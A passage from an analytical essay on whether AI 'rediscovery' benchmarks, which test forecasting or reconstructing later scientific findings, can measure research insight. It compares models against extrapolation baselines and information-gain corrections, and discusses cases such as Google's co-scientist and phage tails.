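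Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that what matters most in science is questioning what everyone else takes for granted. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but who as a doctoral student could invent only "a rather useless variation of a known theory". He fears that developers are building AI in the image of that student, because the tests they report have known answers. He argues that breakthroughs come from asking new questions, and his examples include Copernicus, special relativity and CRISPR. By his account, biologists knew CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

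Wolf applies the same standard to move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo. He considers it a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of the game, and says that inventing Go would be closer to a real breakthrough. He also claims that language models haven't produced new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. Newer results have weakened that claim, but his argument about questions doesn't depend on it.

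Critics of rediscovery tests can't simply cite Wolf for support. He objects to exams with set questions, but he accepts that rediscovery could reveal insight if the target were remarkable enough and the system found the question for itself. In a postscript, he suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about, "a modern equivalent of special relativity", and watching whether it starts to ask the right questions. This resembles the Einstein test, which checks whether a system can make a historic leap from what people knew beforehand.

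Whether a rediscovery score can detect this kind of insight depends on the test. If the tester supplies the research question, a hit can't show that the system chose a good one. Li and colleagues let the system propose the problem too, but their P mark, which measures agreement on the problem, is the same whether everyone was working on the problem or nobody had noticed it. Their answer key also covers only a few months, so it could omit a neglected question, which the field may go on missing for years.

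The computer scientist Donald Knuth's experience is a counterexample to this definition. He had been working on an open problem for several weeks when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had solved it, and he praised the result as an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The question was his own, so on this definition the model showed no insight. Knuth may have been generous, but mathematicians also give each other great credit for answering questions that someone else posed.

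### Understanding why a finding holds

Suppose two systems propose that the casing glue is ruining the invented batteries. One got there by going through a list of parts. The other noticed that the damage is worst near the casing and reasoned that something there must be giving off acid. Both earn the same hit, but only the second has grounds to predict that batteries with more glue will fail sooner and that a sealed joint will help. One hit can't distinguish the two systems. Several hits that all follow from one mechanism would be better evidence, as long as the answer key covers enough time to include the later papers.

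On this definition premise 4 is nearly true, since someone can extend a trend without knowing what causes it. The definition also resembles the standard in a LessWrong discussion from early 2025. One contributor, Cole Wyeth, had written that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Another, Demski, asked for counterexamples and offered a rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. The chemist reportedly asked a language model, which gave a plausible causal explanation and suggested a change to the set-up that worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that he assumed the model had copied it, but he couldn't find it anywhere, even when he knew what to look for.

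If the story is true, it fits the definition fairly well, since an explanation led to a successful remedy. Demski thinks such things are plausible because a model pieces together a picture of the world from scattered information. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. He admits that the researchers already knew the answer.

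Other contributors proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs, a few of which produced a record-sized cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line). A sceptic objected that the model was only one component of a larger search, and that he had heard of no work that built on the result. Someone else had mentioned follow-up papers, but these tried other ways of running the search, so they don't show that anyone built on the cap set itself.

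Google's AI "co-scientist" caused a similar dispute. It produced five hypotheses for a team of biologists, one of which the team had already confirmed but not published. Its defenders were impressed, particularly because another of the five was new to the team, who thought it worth investigating. Sceptics replied that if a system makes enough suggestions, people who know the answer will recognise it in one of them. They also pointed out that the team had given the system a related finding of its own.

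The sceptics' standard was "conceptual knowledge production", and they said that proving any open conjecture would count unless someone had constructed it for the purpose. One contributor thought this was a double standard. He argued that human insight in mathematics also involves a lot of blind search, in which someone has five half-baked ideas, rejects four, and finds something interesting while failing at the fifth. When a model generates the ideas and a person rejects the bad ones, he said, they have produced the insight together. Wyeth's side answered that in the example under discussion, a mathematics paper written with a model's help, people had apparently proved the results first.

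Part of the challenge, the claim that models "haven't proven any theorems that anyone cares about," no longer stands. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found three problems on well-known lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, none of them made up for AI to solve. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a question about systems of polynomial equations, which a mathematician and Claude Fable refuted in three and more dimensions. But mathematicians had chosen the questions, and a solved problem doesn't by itself show that anyone understands why the answer holds. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expects AI to settle about 99% of today's open questions by the end of 2026, with people understanding few of the answers. METR calls his view extreme.

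Swanson's fish-oil proposal is a counterexample to the definition, because he made it with little knowledge of medicine. His later success with magnesium didn't come from a deeper understanding of Raynaud's syndrome either. Picking one useful connection from thousands still looks like insight, even though he couldn't have explained the disease.

### If most research is ordinary

The best reply to premise 4 comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, in which they accept their field's theories and methods and solve the puzzles these leave open. Revolutions, in which a field replaces its basic framework, are rare. A standard that only revolutions meet would therefore imply that most scientists lack insight, including many who have spent their careers solving hard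 puzzles well.

Wolf sets a standard of this kind. He thinks that paradigm shifts happen perhaps once or twice a year and that the rest of science is "mostly noise", which would allow at most 200 insights in a century. But by that standard, most of the work that made his own example possible was noise. Doudna and Charpentier could propose a new use for CRISPR only because other biologists had spent 25 years working out what it does.

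The reply defeats Wolf's standard, but premise 4 can rest on a lower one. Adams's battery started no revolution, yet it was more than a competent colleague would have proposed, unlike Engelgau's pedal. A critic can apply this standard to people and machines alike. If anyone who had read last year's papers could have proposed a study, the proposal is weak evidence of insight. If most published studies are like that, proposing most of them took little insight, and extrapolation doesn't become insight by being common. The Supreme Court took a similar view of inventions when it warned against patents for advances that "would occur in the ordinary course without real innovation".

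A critic who applies this standard fairly has to accept that if much of science needs little insight of this kind, a system without it might still do much of science.

Normal science may also need insight at a stage that these tests leave out. Kuhn observed that scientists can often anticipate the result of a puzzle in some detail, and that the difficulty is in finding a way to reach it. A biologist may know roughly what a protein's structure will look like and still need years and several clever ideas to determine it. When a system submits only proposals and the answer key contains findings, a hit shows that the system identified the result, but a biologist would recognise most of the ingenuity in the work of obtaining it.

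## How much of a score extrapolation alone can earn

According to Premise 3, a system can earn a high rediscovery score by extrapolation. A system can clearly earn some points this way, so the dispute is over how many. A tester can estimate this by running the same test on a baseline method too simple to contain any insight.

### Handing back an old paper

Ajith and colleagues tested how well models could reconstruct a future paper from its key references. One baseline was a random paper from the same subject category, and another was one of the key references, chosen at random and submitted unchanged. They also submitted a paraphrase of the real abstract to see what a perfect answer would score. GPT-5 graded every attempt on their scale from 1 to 10.

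| What the judge compared with the real paper | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the paper's own key references, unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o's proposal | 4.71 |
| GPT-5's proposal | 5.64 |
| Proposal of a GPT-5 agent that could search earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real paper | 10.00 |

GPT-5 scores 4.37 points above the random paper. The unchanged reference, which proposes nothing and only repeats published work, scores 3.04 points above it, or about 70% of GPT-5's lead. The unchanged reference also beats two small models, which scored 4.03 and 3.99 after the team trained them on almost 45,000 papers from the previous year.

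Real extrapolation could probably score more than 70%. Someone extrapolating would take the reference a step further, perhaps by trying its method on a newer kind of model, and some of those steps would match the real paper.

However, the 70% figure holds only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, and it may not be. The team taught the judge the scale with worked examples in which one of the target's key references stood for a score of 1 and a paraphrase of the target stood for 10. GPT-5 wrote the steps between by changing one aspect at a time. Yet when the judge graded key references in the test, it gave them 4.31 on average. If proposals begin to share the real paper's central idea only at around 5 or 6, then GPT-5's last 1.33 points are worth more than the 3.04 that the reference earned.

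The size of the lead also depends on the judge. On a sample of 1,000 papers, GPT-5 led the unchanged reference by 1.36 points with itself as judge and by 0.60 with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge. The two judges ranked the systems in much the same order. GPT-5 may favour its own writing, though Claude Opus 4.5 didn't rank itself first.

The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. GPT-5 would average 5.64 if each of its proposals were a little closer to the real paper than a reference is, or if three in four were no closer than a reference and the fourth scored 9.6. The second pattern would be much better evidence of insight, because a near-perfect match is hard to reach by staying close to one old paper. The agent's 9 for "answerability directions" shows that such matches happen at least sometimes.

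Finally, the baseline is given the references that the future paper went on to use. A real forecaster would not have these, and systems do badly when they have to pick them themselves. The models were given the same references, so comparing them with the baseline is fair, but both scores are higher than they would be in real forecasting.

### Following the trend lines

Extending a trend is closer to what the critics have in mind. Ajith and colleagues sorted AI papers into 202 topics and asked how each topic's share of papers would change from one year to the next. Their simplest serious method fitted a straight line to each topic's monthly paper counts and extended it.

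For single topics, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is perfect. For 4,334 pairs of topics that appear together in papers, the correlation was 0.57. The line was worse at predicting the size of the changes, with an R² of 0.15 for single topics and 0.19 for pairs. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and predicting the true average change every time has an R² of 0. Extending a straight line would therefore give a fair idea of which topics were about to grow but a poor idea of how much.

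Other simple signals did about as well. When the team scored topics by how many citations their papers had received, the correlation rose to 0.61, but the predicted sizes were so far off that R² fell to −2.37. The team didn't try more sophisticated forecasting methods, which might do better.

Predicting that a topic will grow is much easier than predicting what its papers will find. *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* describes how ForeSCITE, the biomedical system that extends lines of research, extrapolates individual claims. The system represents the meaning of each published conclusion as a list of 1,024 numbers and sorts about three million conclusions into 407 themes. Within each theme, a simple classifier learns to tell the oldest quarter of the conclusions from the newest quarter, with 85% accuracy on average. This classifier defines a direction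 from old to new. ForeSCITE moves an existing conclusion in that direction and has a language model write the sentence that corresponds to the new position.

The system never checks whether a hypothesis is true or worth testing. Still, it outperformed five methods that prompted a language model directly, two of which also retrieved relevant literature, on the share of proposed pairs of biomedical entities that were new and appeared in later papers. This is the most direct support for premise 3, because the system does little more than extrapolate a trend, although the language model that writes the sentences contributes some knowledge of its own. The measure is loose, however, because a pair counts as confirmed even if the hypothesis says that a drug cures a disease and a later paper reports that it doesn't.

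### Broad forecasts and a small model

The test by Li and colleagues gives an extrapolator many more chances, because a forecast can match any later paper on its topic. They set twelve monthly cut-offs between July 2024 and June 2025 for each of their 52 topics, for a total of 624 episodes.

The team varied how they presented the earlier literature. In the plainest version, the forecasting model read up to 20 recent abstracts. In another, it read only a paragraph of about eight sentences, which a model had condensed from extracts of up to 60 recent papers.

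| Model | Hit@5 from recent abstracts | Hit@5 from the summary | Precision from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 94.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 95.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 53.2% | 17.2% |

The eight-sentence summary helped every model by a wide margin, even though it leaves out nearly all the detail of individual papers. It keeps the field's main themes and open problems, which is roughly the information useful for extrapolation. But the summary also draws on more papers and requires an extra step by a model, so the team doesn't credit the improvement to condensing alone.

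The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because five ideas that each had a 45% chance of a hit would produce at least one hit 95% of the time if the chances were independent. A typical episode also had about 300 papers that an idea could hit.

The smaller of Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models has only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), yet it beat GPT-4.1, a more capable OpenAI model, by 19 percentage points. To find out why, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how specific and testable 832 forecasts were, without showing it the later papers or which model wrote each forecast. On a scale from 0 to 12, where higher scores mean more general forecasts, GPT-4.1's summary-based forecasts averaged 3.58 and the smaller Qwen model's averaged 6.58.

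Broad forecasts have more ways to match a later paper. The team compared each forecast with the ten later papers most similar to it. On average, a GPT-4.1 forecast matched 0.57 of the ten, and a forecast from the small Qwen model matched 1.47. Qwen's forecasts were more often broad, like "look for better additives" in the invented battery field.

We don't know how much of the 19-point lead came from breadth. The lead shrank only to 16 points when the team required the highest mark for how fully the later paper carried out the idea. But that mark doesn't control for breadth, because a paper can fully carry out a vague idea. The newer Qwen3.5-9B also scored far below both of its predecessors, and the team didn't rate the breadth of its forecasts. We wouldn't expect a real measure of research insight to rank these models in this order.

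All the methods in the comparison used a language model, and none simply repeated a recent paper. The method closest to plain trend-following grouped recent papers into clusters, ranked the clusters by recent activity and asked GPT-4.1 to forecast from them. Its Hit@5 was 62.5%, higher than for forecasts from abstracts and lower than for forecasts from the summary. A baseline that submitted the five latest titles would have shown how much of the 95% score can be reached without forecasting.

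### What newer models get

The models in these two tests are a year or more old, and testers have since tried better ones on narrower targets. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the earlier literature cited by a published paper and asked each for five hypotheses. Other models judged whether each hypothesis matched the paper's real idea. Across 643 papers from six fields, the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched with 13.3% of its hypotheses. Like GPT-5 in *PreScience*, it had the earlier work that the real papers built on but still missed the idea most of the time.

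The team then pooled 20 hypotheses from the four best models, had the models criticise and revise them, and held a tournament to choose five, all without any new literature. On average, 36.0% of the chosen five matched. The figure was 31.1% on the 236 papers published after the models' training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain much of the match rate. A defender can say that picking the best idea is part of what good scientists do, while a critic can say that the tournament picked the likeliest idea, which takes skill at extrapolation.

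Systems do worst at finding directions that were still little noticed at the cut-off. The answer key of *BackTrend* contains 66 such early lines of work behind AI topics that had matured by 2024, and systems could use evidence only up to the end of 2023. The best system scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and coverage, and no system's first ten answers covered more than 18.5% of the key.

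The low scores show that language models are poor at finding faint trends, but they don't show how well a dedicated extrapolator would do. A line of work entered the key only if its share of papers had started low and was already rising steadily before the cut-off, so someone who counted phrases in the right papers might have spotted many of these trends. The researchers left out the traditional programs that do such counting because their output doesn't fit the format of the test.

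*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested nearly the newest models available and replaced the yes-or-no hit with a measure of how unexpected a real idea is to a model. As in Twenty Questions, the model asks about the unseen paper, such as which field it belongs to, and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model that knows the paper picks the right answer, and the first model receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer, which is 1.74 bits for 30% and 1 bit for 50%. The game continues until the first model submits an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same as the paper's.

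The team proves that if a model needs K bits of help in total to produce an idea, it would have produced the idea without help with a probability of at least 2^−K. On 87 popular machine-learning papers from May to September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least help, with a median of 69.9 bits. The median was 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For 69.9 bits, the minimum chance is roughly one in 10²¹, although the true chance may be much higher. The team also warns that a model can have good ideas of its own while being very unlikely to have one particular idea.

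The breakdown of the bits is more useful for premise 3. On the 74 papers where Opus 5 succeeded, it needed 72.2 bits on average. Locating the field took 11.6 bits, naming the type of contribution took 3.5, and finding single missing concepts as keywords took 43.7. Almost half of the keyword bits came from cases where the model's suggestions didn't include the right phrase, and it had to guess the first two letters and try again. If extending the field's trends were enough to reach these ideas, the model would have suggested the key concepts more often.

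There are two reasons for caution. Each target paper was the most popular of its day, and such papers may be harder to predict than ordinary ones. Also, Wen and colleagues tested only language models, so we don't know how well a trend line or a human expert would have done.

### Counting only the gain over a baseline

Defenders of rediscovery scores can accept all of this and reply that testers should correct the scores. If a simple method would have predicted a finding, a system should get little credit for predicting it too. The usual correction is to have both the system and the simple method assign probabilities, and to reward the system only for being closer to what happened.

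Suppose the tester draws up a list of candidate findings at the cut-off. For each one:

- p is the baseline's probability that the field will publish it before the answer key closes
- q is the system's probability for the same event
- y is 1 if the field does publish it and 0 if it doesn't

Consider a single candidate. If the finding appears, the system gave the actual outcome a probability of q and the baseline gave it p, so the system did better by a factor of q/p. If the finding doesn't appear, the factor is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Multiplying the factors for all the candidates shows how many times more probable the system made the whole set of outcomes than the baseline did, if each forecaster treats the candidates as independent. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and y switches on the term that applies:

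G = Σ [ y log₂(q/p) + (1 − y) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

The sum is over all candidates, and G is the system's gain in bits. Each extra bit doubles the factor by which the system beat the baseline.

A system that copies the baseline has q = p for every finding, so it gains nothing. If a finding's true chance is r, the expected gain is r log₂(q/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This is highest when q = r and falls as q moves away from r in either direction, so a system that exaggerates gains less on average than one that states the true chance.

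Earthquake researchers have used this kind of score for decades. Their baseline is often a Poisson process, in which earthquakes occur at random at a fixed average rate. According to *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008), Kagan and Knopoff proposed in 1977 to measure a forecasting method by how many bits per earthquake it gains over the baseline.

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the correction. System A forecasts ten findings that everyone half expects, and six appear. System B forecasts twenty unlikely ones, and two appear.

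| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 10 | 20 |
| Baseline's probability for each (p) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| System's probability for each (q) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Findings that appeared | 6 | 2 |
| Gain for each that appeared | log₂(0.6/0.5) = 0.263 | log₂(0.1/0.01) = 3.322 |
| Gain for each that didn't | log₂(0.4/0.5) = −0.322 | log₂(0.9/0.99) = −0.138 |
| Total gain | about 0.3 bits | about 4.2 bits |

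System A has a much higher hit rate than System B, 60% against 10%, but B has a much larger gain over the baseline. A assigned the outcomes only 1.2 times the probability that the baseline did, while B assigned them 18 times the probability. Luck also explains A's hits better than B's. If the baseline's probabilities were exactly right, six or more of A's ten findings would appear 38% of the time, but two or more of B's twenty would appear less than 2% of the time.

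B's lead depends on very few events, however. With one hit it would have gained 0.7 bits, and with none it would have lost 2.75 bits. A tester who wants to reward long shots needs to include many of them.

The correction answers premise 3 in principle. If the baseline is the best available extrapolator, extrapolation adds nothing to the corrected score on average, so any remaining score must come from something else. In practice, the correction is hard to apply because most testers collect ideas without probabilities, and many findings would not appear on a list drawn up in advance. In the invented battery field, for example, nobody would have listed the acid in the glue.

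Wen and colleagues avoid both problems, since their questions extract probabilities from the model and can lead to an idea that nobody listed. They score a finding that did appear as −log₂ q, so subtracting the system's score from a baseline's gives the system's gain. With GLM 5.3 as the baseline, Fable 5.1's gain would be about 32 bits, a rough estimate from the two medians. A critic would want a plain extrapolator as the baseline instead.

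### What the correction cannot fix

The gain depends on the baseline, and there is no neutral way to choose one. System B's forecasts and hits stay the same in every row of this table.

| Baseline's probability for each of B's findings | B's gain |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.6 bits |
| 0.01 | 4.2 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.6 bits |
| 0.1 | 0 bits |

The same difficulty arises in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, the ForeSCITE paper, which reports how often a random new pair of entities would turn up in later papers. The rate is 0.00095% if every entity is equally likely to enter a pair. It is 0.689%, or 725 times as high, if entities that already appear in many pairs are more likely to enter new ones. Both are reasonable meanings of "chance", but the system would gain 9.5 bits more for a confirmed pair if the baseline probability were the first rate instead of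 the second.

Even a baseline that everyone accepts can score differently depending on how it is set up. The section on information gain in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* compares two ways of setting up a Poisson baseline for earthquakes. One overestimates the chance of an earthquake and so scores worse, which makes any forecast compared with it look better.

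Some of the disagreement over baselines comes from people asking different questions. According to *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026), the gain over pure randomness measures how predictable earthquakes are, while the gain over the strongest existing model measures what a new model adds. Similarly, a system's gain over chance on a rediscovery test supports only the conclusion that it can predict its field. To support a claim of research insight, the system would have to beat the best extrapolator anyone can build, and preferably also a panel of competent researchers. Someone could always build a better extrapolator later, which would erase part of the gain, so the tester has to fix the baseline before seeing the results to avoid arguments afterwards.

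The correction also makes leaked answers more damaging. If a system has memorized one surprising paper from its training data and gives it a probability of 0.99, where the baseline gave 0.01, it gains 6.6 bits, more than all of System B's forecasts together. In a raw score, that paper would be one hit among many. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing any paper that one of their models could recall from its title.

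A system can also lose credit by misjudging how likely its ideas are to be right. If System B had given each of its twenty findings a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would have proposed the same ideas and had the same two hits, but its gain would have been −6.5 bits. A scientist with brilliant hunches and far too much confidence in them would lose credit in the same way, though most people would still say she had insight.

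Lastly, an unexpected finding may be unimportant. Suppose a battery researcher reports that additive A turns the liquid faintly yellow. If the baseline gave this a probability of 0.001 and the system gave it 0.1, the system gains 6.6 bits. Now suppose a cheap replacement for additive A is found to work. If the baseline gave this a probability of 0.5 and the system gave it 0.9, the system gains only 0.85 bits, though this finding could matter to millions of people.

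A tester could try to weight each finding by its importance. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) did something like this for raw scores. It matched ideas with papers from the following 30 months and gave more credit when the papers had more citations or were accepted at a recognised venue. Systems that could look up recent literature scored 2.5 times as high as those that couldn't. Ideas that a language model judged more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29.

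Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never come to anything. A critic of rediscovery tests could read the same correlation as evidence that the scores favour whatever the field was about to do, especially since citations tend to go to work on popular topics. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing whether the unmatched ideas were bad or just never pursued, which can't be determined from the later papers.

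## Who supplies the question and the ingredients

Many testers give the system the research question, the earlier papers that the real discovery combined, or both. If insight lies in choosing what to ask and what to combine, these tests leave out the part of research that requires it. Subtracting a baseline's score can't correct for this help, because the baseline gets the same material.

In the invented battery field, Paper Z reported that glue in the casing slowly releases acid, which ruins the battery. A tester could check in several ways whether a system can anticipate this:

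| What the tester supplies | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|
| The field's papers up to the cut-off | Ask why the batteries fail, suspect the casing and think of the glue |
| The question "Why do these batteries fail?" | Suspect the casing and think of the glue |
| The question, a paper on acids in casing glue and a paper on how acid damages electrodes | Put the two papers together |
| The hypothesis "Casing glue has no effect on battery life" | Guess that it does |

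A system could score the same hit in every row, but in the top row it would have done something no battery researcher had managed, while in the bottom row it would only have guessed that a published study found an effect where it looked for one. A tester can prepare the help in the lower rows only by starting from the finished paper, because that paper shows which question led to a finding and which earlier work mattered.

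### Two papers that belong together

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, gave language models summaries of two "parent" papers and asked for the core insight of a later paper that built on both. To prepare the test, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each later paper, name two earlier works whose ideas it combined, and explain how the two fit together. A newer Gemini model then rewrote the explanation as a standalone statement, which serves as the answer key. The models being tested therefore start with two papers that are known to fit together and have to work out how.

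The team illustrates the task with AlphaGo. One parent paper shows that neural networks can pick promising actions from complicated inputs, and the other shows that a program can improve by playing against itself. From these, the system should propose a network that learns to choose moves and judge positions, then improves through self-play. A good student given only these two papers might come up with most of that idea, whereas AlphaGo's designers were choosing from the whole literature on games, search and learning.

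He-Yueya and colleagues divide automated discovery into choosing the parents and generating the insight. They study only the second step and assume that an "oracle" has already chosen the parents. They concede that some scientific tasks may not allow this separation, and they leave building a system that finds its own parents to future work. They don't estimate how much harder that would be.

Being given the right pair of papers saves a forecaster at most about 37 bits. The collection that Ajith and colleagues assembled for *PreScience* holds about 502,000 papers, which make 126 billion pairs, and a forecaster with no idea which papers matter would need 37 bits to identify one pair. That is about half of the 72 bits that Claude Opus 5 needed on average to reach a real paper's idea in the guessing game of Wen and colleagues. A good system would save less, because any specialist could rule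 out nearly all the pairs, but the help is not negligible.

Even with this help, the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro graded each proposal from 1 to 10. A 3 or 4 means the proposal shares the topic but not the insight, and a 5 or 6 means it overlaps with the insight but misses at least one core mechanism.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 4.75 |
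| Qwen3-4B, trained to reproduce real insights | 5.01 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 |

GIANTS-4B is also based on Qwen3-4B, but the team trained it by trial and error. The model wrote eight proposals for each pair of parents and was rewarded for those a judge found closest to the real insight.

Two papers can lead to many worthwhile ideas, so a low score on a rediscovery test doesn't always mean that a model failed to find a good one. This weakens the defence that low scores show combining the right papers is a hard step in itself, since models would have found the idea if the papers had given it away. He-Yueya and colleagues call the real insight "just one of many possible subsequent ideas", and their own data include cases where several later papers had the same two parent papers. The team kept only the insight of the most cited one, so a system that proposed one of the others would have scored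 badly for a published idea.

The success of GIANTS-4B also has two possible interpretations. Its extra training used only papers on language technology from before July 2023, yet it improved in all 16 subject groups of the test, and it scored higher on quantitative biology (6.65) than on language papers (5.50). So it seems to have learned a general way of connecting two papers, which is roughly what a defender means by skill at synthesis. A critic can answer that it learned the kind of connection Gemini models tend to describe, since they wrote the answer key for every field. Two doctoral students compared 30 pairs of proposals and nearly always found GIANTS-4B's closer to the key than the original model's. But because they used the same Gemini-written key, their judgments don't settle which interpretation is right.

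### Finding the papers without help

Ajith and colleagues tested the step that *GIANTS* leaves out, selecting the prior work. In their task, a system gets the names of a future paper's authors and the earlier literature, and ranks earlier papers by how likely they are to be among the few that the future paper draws on most.

They score the ranking with a measure called nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for a correct paper the nearer it comes to the top. A correct paper at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points:

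- 1 point at rank 1
- 0.63 at rank 2
- 0.29 at rank 10
- 0.15 at rank 100

Papers ranked below 1,000 get no points. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. The median paper in the test has two key references, so a perfect ranking for it would total 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 points.

The two best systems scored 0.15. One was a GPT-5 agent that could search the literature and follow citations, and the other was an agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing ranking methods. For a paper with two key references, a system gets 0.15 if it ranks one of them 16th and leaves the other out of its first 1,000, or if it ranks both at about 290. A simple baseline that lists the papers the authors have cited most often before scored 0.10, so a good part of the small success comes from knowing what the authors usually cite.

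But the 0.15 measures how well a system predicts what one named team will build on, not how well it chooses. A team's choice depends on what its members happened to read and which data they had. An experienced scientist might also score badly while picking excellent papers of her own, but none were tested. There is also some evidence of a weakness beyond choosing references. Ajith and colleagues chained their models together to choose references and write a synthetic year of papers. The papers were less varied than real ones, although their sets of references were more varied, so the sameness probably arose in the writing.

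### A study revealed in steps

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) measures how much each piece of information about a study helps the same models predict its main finding. It uses 45 recent papers in materials science and neighbouring fields. A model first gets only the topic and a research question of fewer than ten words, then also the null hypothesis (the claim of "no effect" that the experiment was meant to test), and finally the experimental procedure. At each step, it predicts the main finding in one sentence. GPT-5 then breaks the prediction and the real finding into small claims about what affects what, and checks which of them agree. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and coverage.

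| Model | Topic and question | Null hypothesis added | Procedure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On average, the null hypothesis added 0.15 and the procedure added almost nothing. A null hypothesis can help because it states what the researchers chose to vary and measure. Lew and colleagues also prepared their material so that the real finding would generally reject it. A model could therefore do well just by reversing the null hypothesis. They didn't test a baseline that does only this, but it would probably have scored quite high, because the judge checks the direction of an effect and gives little weight to its size.

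GPT-5.4's score of 0.70 from the topic and question alone is more impressive, and Lew and colleagues take scores at this step as a sign of innovativeness. But GPT-5 wrote each question after reading the finished paper and its hypothesis. One of the papers reports that plastic reinforced with plant fibres is stiffer and more resistant to heat when the fibres are treated with a natural potash salt instead of the usual sodium hydroxide. From the topic and question alone, GPT-5.4 predicted that potash would do about as well or slightly better, and scored 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that the usual treatment would give greater strength, and scored 0. Both models named potash and sodium hydroxide, which they were unlikely to do unprompted, so the topic or question almost certainly mentioned the comparison and revealed the researchers' idea of trying potash.

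The exact figures deserve little weight. Judging by their titles, about a quarter of the 45 papers are literature reviews, which have no experiment to predict. The "mechanical materials" group includes a study of when to perform tracheostomies, presumably because it deals with mechanical ventilation. Lew and colleagues also warn that GPT-5, as the judge, may favour other GPT models. The method is better than the data, though, because reporting a score for each level of help shows readers how much of a result depends on the question.

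### The borrowed tails

The co-scientist dispute is about how much the researchers revealed. The researchers, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London, study phage satellites. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and a satellite is a stretch of DNA that lives in a bacterium and uses parts of phages to travel to other cells. It travels in a particle with a shell, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the next bacterium and largely determines which species the particle can enter.

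Penadés's team had worked out that satellites of one family can pick up tails from different phages and so spread between species. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, a Turkish summary of a BBC story from February 2025, the team had spent ten years studying how some antibiotic-resistant bacteria arise, and had not published the idea. Penadés put the problem to Google's system, which reached the same conclusion in two days. He then wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

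So the answer was probably not in the system's training data, but much of what was needed to reach it had been published. In 2023 Penadés's group had reported that satellites of this family make their own shells and need only a tail from a phage. Any phage biologist knows that tails help determine which species a particle can infect. The question of how the same satellites come to be in so many species connects these two facts. Someone who has the question and both facts need only suppose that the satellites take tails from more than one kind of phage. This is why sceptics emphasised the related finding that the team had given the system.

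Comparing two days with ten years is also misleading, because the team's years include the experiments that showed the idea to be true, and the system ran none. We know about the case only because one of the system's five hypotheses matched, so we can't infer from it how often such matches occur.

There are still good reasons to credit the system. It had to identify tails as the part that mattered, when satellites could in principle spread between species in other ways. Swanson's fish-oil proposal also used only published facts, and few people would deny him credit for putting them together. Penadés stresses another of the system's ideas, which was new and which his team began to investigate. If experiments confirm it, it will be better evidence than the match, because nobody could have hinted at the answer.

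An easy way to find out how hard the last step was would have been to give phage biologists who hadn't heard the result the same question and background paper, and ask each for their five best guesses. If half of them had mentioned tails from other phages, the critics would have been right about this case, and if none had, the system would deserve most of the praise it received.

### The repeats beside an enzyme

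In a case from September 2026, people told the model much less, and the dispute is about what it may have known. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found the enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA.

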